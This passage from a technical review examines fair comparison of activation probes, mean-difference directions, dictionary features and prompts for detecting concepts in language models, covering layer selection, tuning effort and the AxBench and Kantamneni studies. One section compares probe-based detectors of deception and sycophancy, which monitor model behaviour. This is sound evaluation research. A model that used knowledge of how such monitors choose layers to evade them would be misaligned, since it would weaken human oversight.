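The simplest procedure is to fix a depth before seeing any results, as Sadeghi and Becker did. In their held-out check, the loss against the best layer was at most 0.006. This procedure uses no labelled texts and can't inflate a score. However, it favours whichever methods work well at that depth, and no single depth suits every concept and model. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, probed three speech recognition models, each with 25 positions that can be read, for the speaker's sex, age and accent. The best positions for the three attributes were 9, 13 and 17 in one model and 12, 8 and 13 in another.

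A researcher can choose the layer with a validation split. They set aside part of the labelled training texts, compute the detector at every layer from the rest, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the texts set aside. They then recompute the detector at that layer from all the training texts and score it once on the test texts. This requires enough labelled texts to set some aside. Kantamneni and colleagues vary how they set hyperparameters with the number of texts. With more than 128, they hold out 20%; with 13 to 128, they use six-fold cross-validation; and with 4 to 12, they repeatedly leave out two texts. With three or fewer, they choose on the training texts themselves.

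That rule would leave 29 of an AxBench concept's 144 training texts for validation. At a true AUROC of 0.85, a score on 29 texts has a standard error of about 0.074. The difference between two layers' scores has a smaller standard error because their errors partly cancel, but it is still about 0.033 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The later layers in the sweep by Sadeghi and Becker usually differ by only about 0.01. A researcher can therefore use the split to avoid a very poor early layer but not to find the best of several good ones, though this matters little if those layers really are about equal.

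Cross-validation within the training data makes better use of the texts than a single split. With five folds, the researcher divides the training texts into five parts. At each layer, the researcher computes the detector from four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. The researcher then chooses the layer with the best average score. For 144 texts, the standard error of that average is about 0.033, less than half that of the single split. Texts that belong together, such as two versions of the same statement, have to stay in the same fold. Otherwise a detector can succeed on a text because it was computed from a closely related one.

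This more careful choice doesn't always produce a better detector. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared cross-validation with two ways of holding out a single set. Most differences in final test AUROC were below 0.01, though cross-validation's advantage over one of the holdout methods reached 0.021 in a comparison with a sample size of 300. Image classifiers are very different from probes, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which cross-validation matters most when labelled data are scarce.

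Nested cross-validation goes one step further and does without a separate test set:

1. Divide all the labelled texts into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other four to choose a layer.
3. Recompute the detector at that layer from all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five scores.

The five rounds may choose five different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than a detector at one layer. Cawley and Talbot recommend this comparison, but it takes more computing time. The table shows how many detectors a researcher has to compute for one method and one concept on a model with 26 layers.

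| Procedure | Detectors to compute | Labelled texts given up |
|---|---|---|
| Depth fixed in advance | 1 | none |
| Validation split | 27 | those held out, until the final fit |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 131 | none |
| Nested five-fold cross-validation | 655 | none, and no separate test set |

For 500 concepts, the nested procedure needs 327,500 detectors per method. This takes little compute for a mean difference, because one pass through the model yields the activations at every layer and each detector then takes two averages. It may take too much compute for a method such as ReFT-r1, which trains its direction through the language model. A researcher may then search all 26 layers for the faster methods and only two for the slower one, which gives the faster methods an advantage even though no test text has influenced any choice.

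For each of five models, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and one of 12 probe variants, which combined four ways of pooling tokens with three regularisation strengths. The chosen probes had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on 152 separate code samples, against 0.49 to 0.52 for the same models' prompted yes-or-no answers. The search can't have inflated the probes' accuracy, because it didn't use these samples. But the samples came from the same source as the probes' training data, which gave the probes a different advantage over the prompts.

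The layer can also be chosen with labels from other subject areas. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this to detect false answers or wrong reasoning steps in an area with few labels. At each layer, it computes a mean-difference direction from 70% of the data in each of the other, labelled areas and measures its AUROC on the remaining 30%. It then uses the layer with the highest average AUROC across those areas for the target area. This requires no labels from the target area, but it relies on the best depth being similar across areas, and it selects the layer by the mean difference's performance, which could favour that method.

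### One layer for all methods, or one for each

Researchers can use held-out data to choose a separate layer for each method or one layer for all of them. With separate layers, the ranking compares the methods as a careful user would deploy them, while with a shared layer it compares what they extract from the same activations. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a shared layer requires a selection rule, and most rules in use choose the layer based on one method's results.

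Choosing one layer for all concepts by the average cross-validated AUROC over 500 concepts reduces the standard error from 0.033 to about 0.0015. The same averaging can choose a separate layer for each method, shared by all concepts, and it also avoids using the test texts. A shared layer is worse for concepts with an unusual best depth. *SkillEval* (2026) reports the validation AUROC of six measures of the quality of instructions written for AI agents. When all six share layer 16, five are within 0.031 of their best score at any sampled layer, but the sixth scores 0.889, compared with 0.992 at layers 4 and 8.

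*PoolBench* (2026), which compares ways of pooling tokens, picks one shared layer from an early, a middle and a late candidate. It uses the layer with the highest training-data AUROC, averaged over concepts, for a detector that averages the activations of all tokens. Averaging is itself one of the pooling methods compared, so the shared layer is the best of the three for that method. *PoolBench* then correlates the AUROCs of individual concepts between layers and concludes that the ranking of pooling methods is stable. But a high correlation across concepts only shows that the same concepts stay easy or hard, and the ranking of pooling methods could still change. A direct check would rank the methods separately at each of the three layers.

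Choosing the layer with the best validation score averaged over methods favours the kind of method with the most entries. If a ranking includes five linear detectors and one dictionary feature, the linear detectors contribute five-sixths of the average. Choosing a separate layer for each method avoids this problem and doesn't disadvantage prompting, which uses no layer. However, a dictionary method can still only be tested at layers for which a dictionary exists.

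Reporting results at every layer lets readers compare the rules for choosing one. A plot of each method's test AUROC against depth shows where the curves cross and whether a lead holds over many layers or only at one. Readers or researchers may quote the peak of each curve, which again inflates the scores by picking the best of 26 layers. Marking on each curve the layer chosen by validation prevents this. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* also recommends plotting the same curve for a randomly initialised copy of the model. For the paper's largest surviving lead, 0.202, the untrained copy followed the same curve, so the lead came from the model's architecture rather than from what it had learned.

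### A layer chosen by ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main comparison of SAE probes and ordinary probes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their baseline methods did best there. Their SAE probes are classifiers trained on a small number of dictionary features, usually 16 or 128, while the baselines can use all the numbers in an activation.

Choosing layer 20 could hurt the SAE probes more than it appears to. The model might represent a concept with one or two strong features at another layer but spread it thinly over many at layer 20. A probe restricted to a few features would then be at a disadvantage, because it can't add up many weak signals as an ordinary probe can.

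Suppose that 200 independent features at one layer each carry a little information about a concept, with a separation d′ of 0.15. A probe that uses k of them has a d′ of 0.15 × √k. With all 200 features, d′ is 2.12 and the AUROC is 0.93. The AUROC falls to 0.88 with 128 features and 0.66 with 16. If a single feature at another layer had a d′ of 2.12, all three probes would reach an AUROC of about 0.93 there. The probe on all 200 features would score the same at both layers, so its results could not show that the first layer puts the probes with fewer features at a disadvantage.

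The remedy is to choose each method's layer from several candidates using validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues already do for their other settings. The objection is right in principle, but it probably matters less than the example suggests. The example needs a concept that is concentrated at one layer and scattered at another. The study averages over 113 datasets on many subjects, so this would have to happen often for the layer to explain the SAE probes' overall deficit. Still, the layer favoured the side that won, so the result is less secure than if the SAE probes had lost at a layer chosen for them.

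Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge a small error in the opposite direction. They used test AUROC to decide which dictionaries and how many features to carry into their later experiments. They defend this on the grounds that they followed trends over many datasets. The arithmetic for shared choices supports them, since averaging over many datasets leaves little room for a choice to score well by chance.

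### A layer chosen by the mean difference

Bajwa and Poesio chose layers using the simplest detector, a mean-difference direction computed from token-averaged activations. They compared five detectors of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Two of the five use a mean difference and three use logistic regression, with different ways of pooling tokens. For each behaviour, they computed the direction at every layer and scored it by five-fold cross-validation on the training texts, keeping matched texts in the same fold. They then took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy.

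They used the mean difference to choose layers because it needs no training, and they say that this mildly favours it in the later comparison. On new kinds of text, logistic regression with token averaging had the best AUROC for deception (0.722, against 0.696 for the better mean-difference detector) and for high-stakes situations (0.774 against 0.737). The bias can't explain these results, because the layers were chosen using the mean difference. For sycophancy, a mean difference read at the last token came first with 0.879. The layer rule could have helped only this result, but the rule used token averaging, and the token-averaged detectors came last on this behaviour.

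Two earlier studies instead selected their layer with logistic-regression-type probes, according to Bajwa and Poesio. In one, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research compared deception detectors at layer 22 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. They found logistic regression best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, the result their way of choosing the layer would favour. Their finding is more credible because logistic regression also performed best for deception at a layer chosen by the mean difference, although the two results come from models of different sizes.

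The other study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025), used the same 70B model and defined its probes for an arbitrary layer. Bajwa and Poesio report that McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by the cross-validated accuracy of a logistic probe on token-averaged activations. That layer is 39% of the way through the model. The mean-difference rule, with training texts from the same dataset, placed the same concept 62% of the way through the smaller model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models may recognise high stakes earlier. However, the two rules also use different detectors and different measures, since accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. Running both rules on one model would separate the effect of the rule from that of model size.

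A rule that chooses a layer using training texts can barely distinguish between layers once their scores are near the maximum. For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the rule's preference for the earliest layer selected layer 12. The detectors scored far lower on new kinds of deceptive text, and the training scores could not show which layer would transfer best. Choosing the layer on those new texts would have contaminated the final score, but this problem can be avoided by choosing it on several other labelled sources, as in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*.

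### Predicting a good layer without training

If a cheap measurement could identify a good layer without training any detector, no contestant would have to choose. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measurement of this kind, the Linear Accessibility Profile. It uses the logit lens, a technique that takes the activation at an intermediate layer and passes it directly to the model's output stage, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. For a set of prompts with known one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", the main quantity is

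A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct next token gets the highest score when the output stage reads layer ℓ.

The profile includes two other measures. The first is the gap between A_lin and the accuracy reached when a small trained network corrects the activation first, which reveals information that the output stage can't yet use. The second is how strongly later layers amplify a small random change. A_lin alone takes one pass through the model and about 10% extra computation. It needs no training, but it does need prompts with known answers.

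Billa tested the profile on steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the model's output. In all 12 combinations of four models and three families of prompts, steering tended to work better at layers with a higher A_lin, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.93. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five families. For the fifth, geography, the best layer was 22, but A_lin was highest at layer 25, where steering achieved 0.1%.

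None of this shows that A_lin finds good layers for detection, and one of Billa's results suggests that it wouldn't. A trained logistic regression classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A_lin is zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five families. A researcher who used it to choose a detection layer would reject the first 16 of the 26 layers, even though the probe works well there, and would usually choose layer 23 or 24.

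The best layer for steering can come before or after the best layer for detection. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for high-stakes situations and sycophancy, about ten layers before the best detection layers. In one speech model studied by Bourrel and colleagues, the probe for the speaker's sex was most accurate at position 9, but steering had the largest effect at position 23, and probe accuracy and steering effect were uncorrelated across positions (0.004). For age in another model, they peaked at positions 13 and 12, with a correlation of 0.64. A predictor of the best detection layer would need its own test against layers chosen with validation data for several kinds of detector. It would also save less computation than a predictor for steering, because testing each steering layer means running the model again with the direction added, while a single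 pass supplies the activations for detection at every layer.

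## How much does tuning effort change the order?

Researchers can adjust other settings besides the layer. A linear probe has a learning rate and a number of training passes, a dictionary method needs a rule for picking features, and a prompt can be worded in many ways. Better settings raise a method's score, so a ranking partly reflects how hard the researchers looked for good settings for each method.

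In other areas of machine learning, giving every method a similar hyperparameter search has shrunk the gaps between methods or reversed their order. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) ran an automatic tuner on several kinds of recurrent language model and found that the LSTM, the standard design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had been presented as improvements. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) made a similar comparison in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, for methods that train a network to place similar images close together, and found that years of reported progress had produced marginal gains at best.

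### What AxBench tuned

Wu and colleagues list the values they considered for each method that requires training. The table shows these values for the 2B model, with each method's average AUROC over all four sites. Batch size is the number of examples per training step, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights. The two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and input×gradient, train a classifier on the model's last layer and score each token by how strongly the classifier's output depends on that token's activation.

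| Method | Values listed | Combinations | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 4 weight decays, 4 training lengths | 192 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 2 values for each of 2 sparsity settings, 4 training lengths | 192 | 0.938 |
| Gradient-based methods | 4 batch sizes, 5 learning rates, 4 training lengths | 80 | 0.426 and 0.246 |
| SSV | 3 batch sizes, 4 learning rates, 4 training lengths | 48 | 0.912 |
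| Bag of words | 2 penalties, 6 penalty strengths, 2 solvers | 24 | 0.914 |
| DiffMean | none | – | 0.942 |
| Prompt | none | – | 0.929 |
| SAE | none | – | 0.695 |

LAT and PCA have no listed settings either. Wu and colleagues don't say that they ran every combination, so the counts are upper limits. A full search for ReFT-r1, with 192 settings and ten concepts, would need 1,920 training runs at each site, almost four times the 500 runs of the final comparison.

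More settings didn't reliably lead to a higher score. DiffMean has the best average with nothing to tune, and the gradient-based methods have the worst with up to 80 combinations. Some methods may still have been poorly tuned, because their best values may lie outside the ranges tested. The settings chosen for the 2B probe include the largest batch size, the highest learning rate and the longest training tested, and researchers would normally extend a range when the best value is at its end. Wu and colleagues did test two higher learning rates for the 9B probe, but the rate chosen for it was lower than the 2B probe's. For ReFT-r1 and SSV, the shortest training tested was chosen in both models, so even shorter training might have suited them better.

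The lists also give one chosen set of values per model, not one per layer. ReFT-r1 therefore appears to have used the same settings at layer 20 of the 9B model, where it came first, and at layer 31, where it came sixth. If layer 31 needed a different learning rate, part of that drop comes from tuning rather than depth. Retuning ReFT-r1 at layer 31 alone would test this.

### Ten concepts for choosing, 500 for scoring

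Wu and colleagues chose the settings by detection AUROC on only ten concepts, and these ten overlap with the 500 in the final comparison. The overlap has a tiny effect on the average, although it resembles the selection bias that inflates the score of a best layer. The main problem is that ten concepts are too few to identify the best settings.

A simple model shows how the number of concepts affects the ranking of settings. Suppose the true average AUROCs of the 192 settings have a standard deviation of 0.005, and the difference between two settings varies from concept to concept with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average difference over ten concepts then has a standard error of 0.03/√10, or 0.0095. If one setting is truly better than another by 0.005, a test on ten concepts will rank them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. With 500 concepts, the standard error is 0.0013 and the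 order is almost never wrong.

The setting that scores highest on the ten concepts would beat the average setting on them by about 0.023. Of that lead, 0.008 would be real and 0.015 would be luck. The ten concepts make up 2% of the 500, so the luck would add only 0.0003 to the final average, compared with the probe's 0.002 lead over ReFT-r1.

The noise has a larger effect than this. The truly best of the 192 settings would score about 0.014 above the average setting, so the one chosen by tuning on ten concepts would fall about 0.0055 short of the best. DiffMean has no settings to choose, so it avoids this loss. The probe and ReFT-r1 don't, and they trail DiffMean by only 0.002 and 0.004. If the model's assumptions are roughly right, tuning on more concepts could put either of them first. If Wu and colleagues combined the ten concepts from both layers of a language model, the noise would be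 smaller (a standard error of 0.0067) but still large compared with these gaps.

In this model, testing 48 settings on 40 concepts would take the same computing time (1,920 runs) and raise the expected real gain slightly, from 0.008 to 0.009.

The ten tuning concepts aren't a balanced sample of the full 500. For layer 10 of the 2B model, 40% of the tuning concepts are about computer code, compared with 24% of the full set. For layer 20, 10% of the tuning concepts are about code, compared with 21% of the full set. Tuning may therefore have given too much weight to code at layer 10 and too little at layer 20.

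### Methods without a grid still have choices

A blank entry in the tuning table can mean that a method has nothing to tune or that nobody tried to tune it. DiffMean has a fixed formula, but it is also one end of the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied, in which λ controls how much the direction adjusts for scatter. A researcher could tune λ on the same ten concepts. For LAT and PCA, Wu and colleagues report one check, which found no significant difference between using only positive texts and using all texts.

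The prompt received some tuning that the table doesn't show. The detection baseline uses the same instructions that GPT-4o-mini follows when it judges steered texts. While developing these instructions, Wu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the rating worked significantly better than asking for the rating directly. They don't report how many versions they tried or on which texts, so the amount of tuning is unknown.

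Input×gradient has an average AUROC of 0.246, without any step to choose the sign of its scores. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector usually ranks the negative text above the positive one. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, which would raise the average to 0.754 and move input×gradient from last place to eighth, ahead of LAT (0.712) and the plain SAE (0.695). All four sites score below 0.5, so a few labelled texts would probably be enough to choose the sign. Zou and colleagues used labels to set the sign of a LAT direction.

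### Choosing the dictionary feature with labels

The plain SAE detects a concept with the feature whose description defines it. SAE-A instead uses labels to choose a feature from the same dictionary. For every feature, Wu and colleagues took the highest activation in each training text, computed the AUROC against the training labels and kept the feature with the highest AUROC. They did this because the other methods also had access to the training texts.

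This choice raises the average from 0.695 to 0.917 and moves dictionary features from ninth place to fifth. They then trail DiffMean by 0.025 instead of 0.247. The gain is larger at the two 9B sites (0.293 and 0.248) than at the two 2B sites (0.189 and 0.156). The 9B feature lists come from a larger dictionary, which may contain more features close to any given concept, so the described feature may be less likely to be the best one.

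The plain SAE's low score is partly due to the quality of the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts from the description alone, so if the description is wrong or too broad, the feature will fail because it is tested on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to automatic descriptions, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

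SAE-A searches far more candidates than any other method in AxBench. It ranks the 2B dictionary's roughly 16,000 features on 144 labelled training texts, 72 positive and 72 negative. On that many texts, a useless feature has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.048, so the highest AUROC among 16,000 independent useless features would be about 0.69. SAE-A's reported score comes from separate test texts, so this doesn't inflate it. But when the best real feature for a concept has a training AUROC of only 0.7, the search can easily pick a useless one instead.

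The plain SAE shows what a user gets with a description and no labelled data. SAE-A shows what the same dictionary can do with the labels that a probe needs, so a comparison with a trained probe should use SAE-A. The probe can still adjust thousands of weights, while SAE-A uses only one feature with no further training.

Choosing features for detection doesn't help with steering. SAE-A averages 0.157 on the steering scale from 0 to 2, slightly below the plain SAE's 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore changed how features are matched to concepts and tested the new matching on steering. They recorded how often each feature was active in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched features to users' topic tags for those posts. After filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site. They then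 chose each feature's steering strength separately from 20 values.

With these changes, steering with dictionary features came close to LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights, but stayed below prompting. Keeping only the best matches also changed the list of concepts, and prompting scored higher on the new list too, so better matching may not account for the whole gain. The researchers also say that AxBench, unlike their work, used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. The comparison with other methods covers only steering, so it doesn't change the detection ranking.

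### Ten settings for every method

Kantamneni and colleagues put more equal tuning effort into dictionary features and ordinary probes. They used 113 datasets, each labeled with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether a person wrote a text. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the detectors use the activation at the last token. The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 training texts and an average of 1,945 test texts per dataset.

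The baselines come from five families:

- Logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to a few directions of high variance and then fits a logistic regression.
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the labels of the most similar training texts.
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network.

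The SAE probe is a logistic regression on the k dictionary features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative training texts. Every method got ten hyperparameter settings.

Trying ten settings covers more of the options for some methods than for others. Logistic regression has only one hyperparameter, the penalty strength, so ten values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ cover the range in steps of about a factor of 13. The MLP has three depths, three widths, five learning rates and five weight decays, or 225 combinations, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried a random ten. If 5% of the combinations work well, ten random draws miss all of them 60% of the time. Logistic regression most often had the best test AUROC among the baselines, and its better coverage may be part of the reason. The SAE probes are also logistic regressions, so this advantage helps both sides of the comparison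 between SAE probes and baselines.

The SAE probes also got a larger search in total. Kantamneni and colleagues first trained probes on every available Gemma Scope dictionary for the layer, with several values of k, and compared their average test AUROC over the datasets. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but probes did better when more features were active per token and when k was larger. The researchers therefore kept the least sparse dictionary at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features) and used k = 16 and k = 128, which gave six SAE probes to compare with five baselines.

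### The quiver of arrows

A practitioner who already has five kinds of probe wants to know whether a sixth would improve the results. Kantamneni and colleagues answer this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. From a set of methods P, the practitioner picks the one with the highest validation AUROC on a dataset and uses it on the test texts. The value of adding SAE probes to P is

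gain = test AUROC of the pick from P plus SAE probes − test AUROC of the pick from P alone.

The gain is zero whenever a baseline scores highest on validation. It can be negative, because a probe can do well on the validation texts by luck. For example, suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both the validation and test texts, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02. A table with only each method's best test score would not show this loss.

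In the main experiment, adding SAE probes to the quiver slightly lowered the average test AUROC. An SAE probe was selected in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets. The change was zero on the other 99, so the average change on those 14 was about eight times the average over all 113.

SAE probes could have scored highest on validation that often without being better. With 1,024 training texts, about 205 go to validation, and an AUROC of 0.90 then has a standard error of about 0.022. If the sampling errors in two probes' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the AUROCs has a standard error of 0.010. An SAE probe whose true AUROC is 0.01 below the best baseline's would then beat it on validation about 16% of the time, or on about 18 of 113 datasets.

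Kantamneni and colleagues note that adding six SAE probes at once may put them at a disadvantage in this test, because each extra probe is another chance for one to score best on validation by luck. They also compared the best SAE probe with logistic regression without the quiver, and the SAE probe still scored lower on average.

They expected dictionary features to help more when it is hard to train an ordinary probe, so they made the datasets harder in four ways:

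| Condition | What they varied | How they compared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 | quiver |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | quiver |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels from 0 to 50% | one SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed texts | 8 datasets with test texts in another language or style | one SAE probe against logistic regression |

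The last two conditions don't use the quiver because their validation texts no longer resemble the test texts, so validation scores can't identify the right method. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of the four conditions. Validation selected them on as many as 40 datasets, but with the smallest training sets this was mostly because many methods reached a perfect validation AUROC and ties went to the SAE probe.

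The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16. SAE probes clearly beat the baselines on a few datasets but not on average, and they again had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Across eight types of dictionary published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

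### When only one side can pool tokens

Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee equal effort if one method can use information that the other can't. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on dictionary features (SAE probes) slightly outperformed ordinary probes. They used a single dataset of synthetic texts about biological weapons, and their SAE probes used every token by taking each feature's highest activation over the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their SAE probes the same kind of pooling, the results looked much better for dictionary features.

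| Tokens available to each side | Share of datasets on which SAE probes win |
|---|---|
| Both read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes pool all tokens, baseline reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can pool all tokens or read the last one | 8.7% |

Bricken and colleagues had also pooled the activations for their baseline by taking each dimension's maximum over the text. This suits a dictionary feature, where zero means the feature is absent and a high value means it is strongly present. The individual dimensions of an activation don't usually have such a meaning. Their maximums can also come from different tokens, which produces a vector that the model never computed for any token.

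Kantamneni and colleagues instead gave the baseline a learned form of pooling. Their probe has two vectors: v scores each token for the concept, and q determines how much each token counts. For a text with activations h₁ to h_T, the score is

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q).

The weights aₜ add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have h · q of 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. If h · v is 0, 0 and 2 for the same tokens, the text scores 1.82, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The probe can learn to give most of the weight to the few tokens that matter.

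For the SAE probes, the table gives the best of several pooled versions, which slightly inflates their results in the comparison.

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best pooled SAE probe | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sad tweet | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

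Dictionary features would have come out ahead on all four tasks in a study without the attention-pooled probe. On three of those tasks, their lead came from reading more tokens, not from the dictionary.

The win rates come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they used 60 randomly chosen datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the three percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The pooled SAE probe therefore won on about five fewer datasets against the stronger baseline. Four wins in 46 are compatible with a true win rate from about 3% to 20%, so the experiment is too small to show how often the probe would win on new tasks. It does show that most of the apparent gain disappears when the baseline can read the same tokens.

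Another result in favour of dictionary features also came from an uneven comparison. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but their SAE probes pooled all tokens while their ordinary probes read only one. The SAE probes also used every feature in the dictionary, with each value set to 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the thresholding in their own pooled experiment, and it made the SAE probes worse. They didn't test probes on the full dictionary in that comparison, so they leave open the possibility that more work on the SAE probes would change the result. They ask that "equivalent effort should be put into optimizing baselines".

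## What would equal effort mean for a prompt, a probe and a dictionary feature?

Kantamneni and colleagues measured effort by the number of settings tried, and allowed ten for every method. This works fairly well for comparing ordinary probes with probes on dictionary features, since both train in much the same way. It works less well for prompts, because they have no training run and each new wording takes a person's time and many calls to a language model.

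### Four units of effort

A researcher can measure effort by settings tried, compute, labelled texts or human time. Methods matched on one of these usually still differ on the others. The table uses AxBench's 144 labelled texts per concept as an example.

| What the researcher equalises | What stays unequal |
|---|---|
| Settings: ten per method | Compute. Ten probes need ten short training runs, ten prompt wordings need 1,440 calls to a language model, and ten dictionaries may each need a large training run. |
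| Compute: the cost of training one dictionary | Settings. The dictionary method gets one try, and the probe gets more tries than it can use. |
| Labelled texts: 144 per concept | What the labels can do. A probe fits thousands of weights to them, SAE-A picks one feature, and a prompt has room for only a few as examples. |
| Human time: one day per method | Settings. A script can run hundreds of probe settings in a day, but a person may write and check only 20 wordings. |

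The unit used to measure effort can change which method looks better. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared a logistic regression on word counts with a small neural network (a CNN) at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, using 50 random settings of each. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten settings, and the CNN had the higher one beyond that. But one CNN run took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while one logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Measured by time, the CNN needs more than six minutes to catch up, whereas all 50 logistic regressions together took 78 seconds.

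The effort needed to label data depends on whether a person or a model does it. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training texts at about $0.008 per concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts. A person who spent one minute labeling each text would need 2.4 hours. A method that needs no labels therefore saves a great deal of effort if a person would otherwise do the labeling, but almost none if a model would.

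Researchers can also vary the number of labels. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 texts for each of ten concepts and found that its performance levelled off as the number of texts grew. A ranking of methods at six texts per concept could therefore differ considerably from one at 144.

### The choices open to each family

- Linear probes: the type and strength of the penalty on large weights, the optimiser, its learning rate, the batch size and the training length.
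- Directions computed by a formula, such as the mean difference: which tokens supply the averages, how to pool token scores, whether to normalise the activations, and how strongly to adjust for scatter.
- Dictionary features: the width of the dictionary, its sparsity, the number of features the detector uses, and the rule that selects them.
- Prompts: the wording, any worked examples, the answer scale, the number of answers to average, and the model that answers.

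Probes and dictionary methods get most of the attention because their choices look like hyperparameters. The mean difference also has settings to tune, though they are less obvious. Three ways to choose tokens, three pooling rules, two normalisations and the six values of λ that Sadeghi and Becker used make 108 combinations, not far from the 192 that Wu and colleagues listed for the probe.

Normalisation can change the order of the scores if it divides each activation by its own length, but not if it only rescales the direction w. Suppose w is (1, 0) and two texts have activations (3, 4) and (2, 0). Their dot products with w are 3 and 2, so the first text ranks higher. After each activation is divided by its length, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), so the second text ranks higher.

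In AxBench, the detection prompt was tuned less than the probe. Wu and colleagues tuned hyperparameters only for the methods that require training, and they describe their trials of the prompt's wording as work on judging steered texts. For their steering baseline, they had a language model write a separate prompt for each concept, but for detection they inserted each concept and text into a single template.

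The detection prompt allows only the ratings 0, 1 and 2, which may lower its AUROC because ties count as half a win. Suppose the judge gives 70% of positive texts a 2, 20% a 1 and 10% a 0, and gives 2% of negative texts a 2, 8% a 1 and 90% a 0. The positive text then scores higher in 86.6% of pairs and ties in 12%, so the AUROC is 0.926, close to the prompt's real average of 0.929. If a finer scale ordered three quarters of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC would rise to 0.956, above every method's average in AxBench. The shares are invented, so this only shows that the scale is worth tuning. Averaging several ratings of the same text would also break ties, but it would take several times as many judge calls.

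The choice of model to answer the detection prompt also matters. GPT-4o-mini answered it, while the activation methods used activations from Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini had also written the positive texts from the same concept descriptions, so it may have interpreted vague descriptions the same way both times. A researcher who only wants to know whether a text contains a concept can reasonably use the best model available, but one comparing ways to get an answer out of Gemma should prompt Gemma.

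### The expected best score after n tries

No single budget suits every reader, so Dodge and colleagues propose reporting a curve. For each number of tries n, the curve shows the expected validation score of the best of n random settings. Researchers can compute it from the scores of one search they have already run.

Sort the scores of all B settings from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The estimate is

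E(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ].

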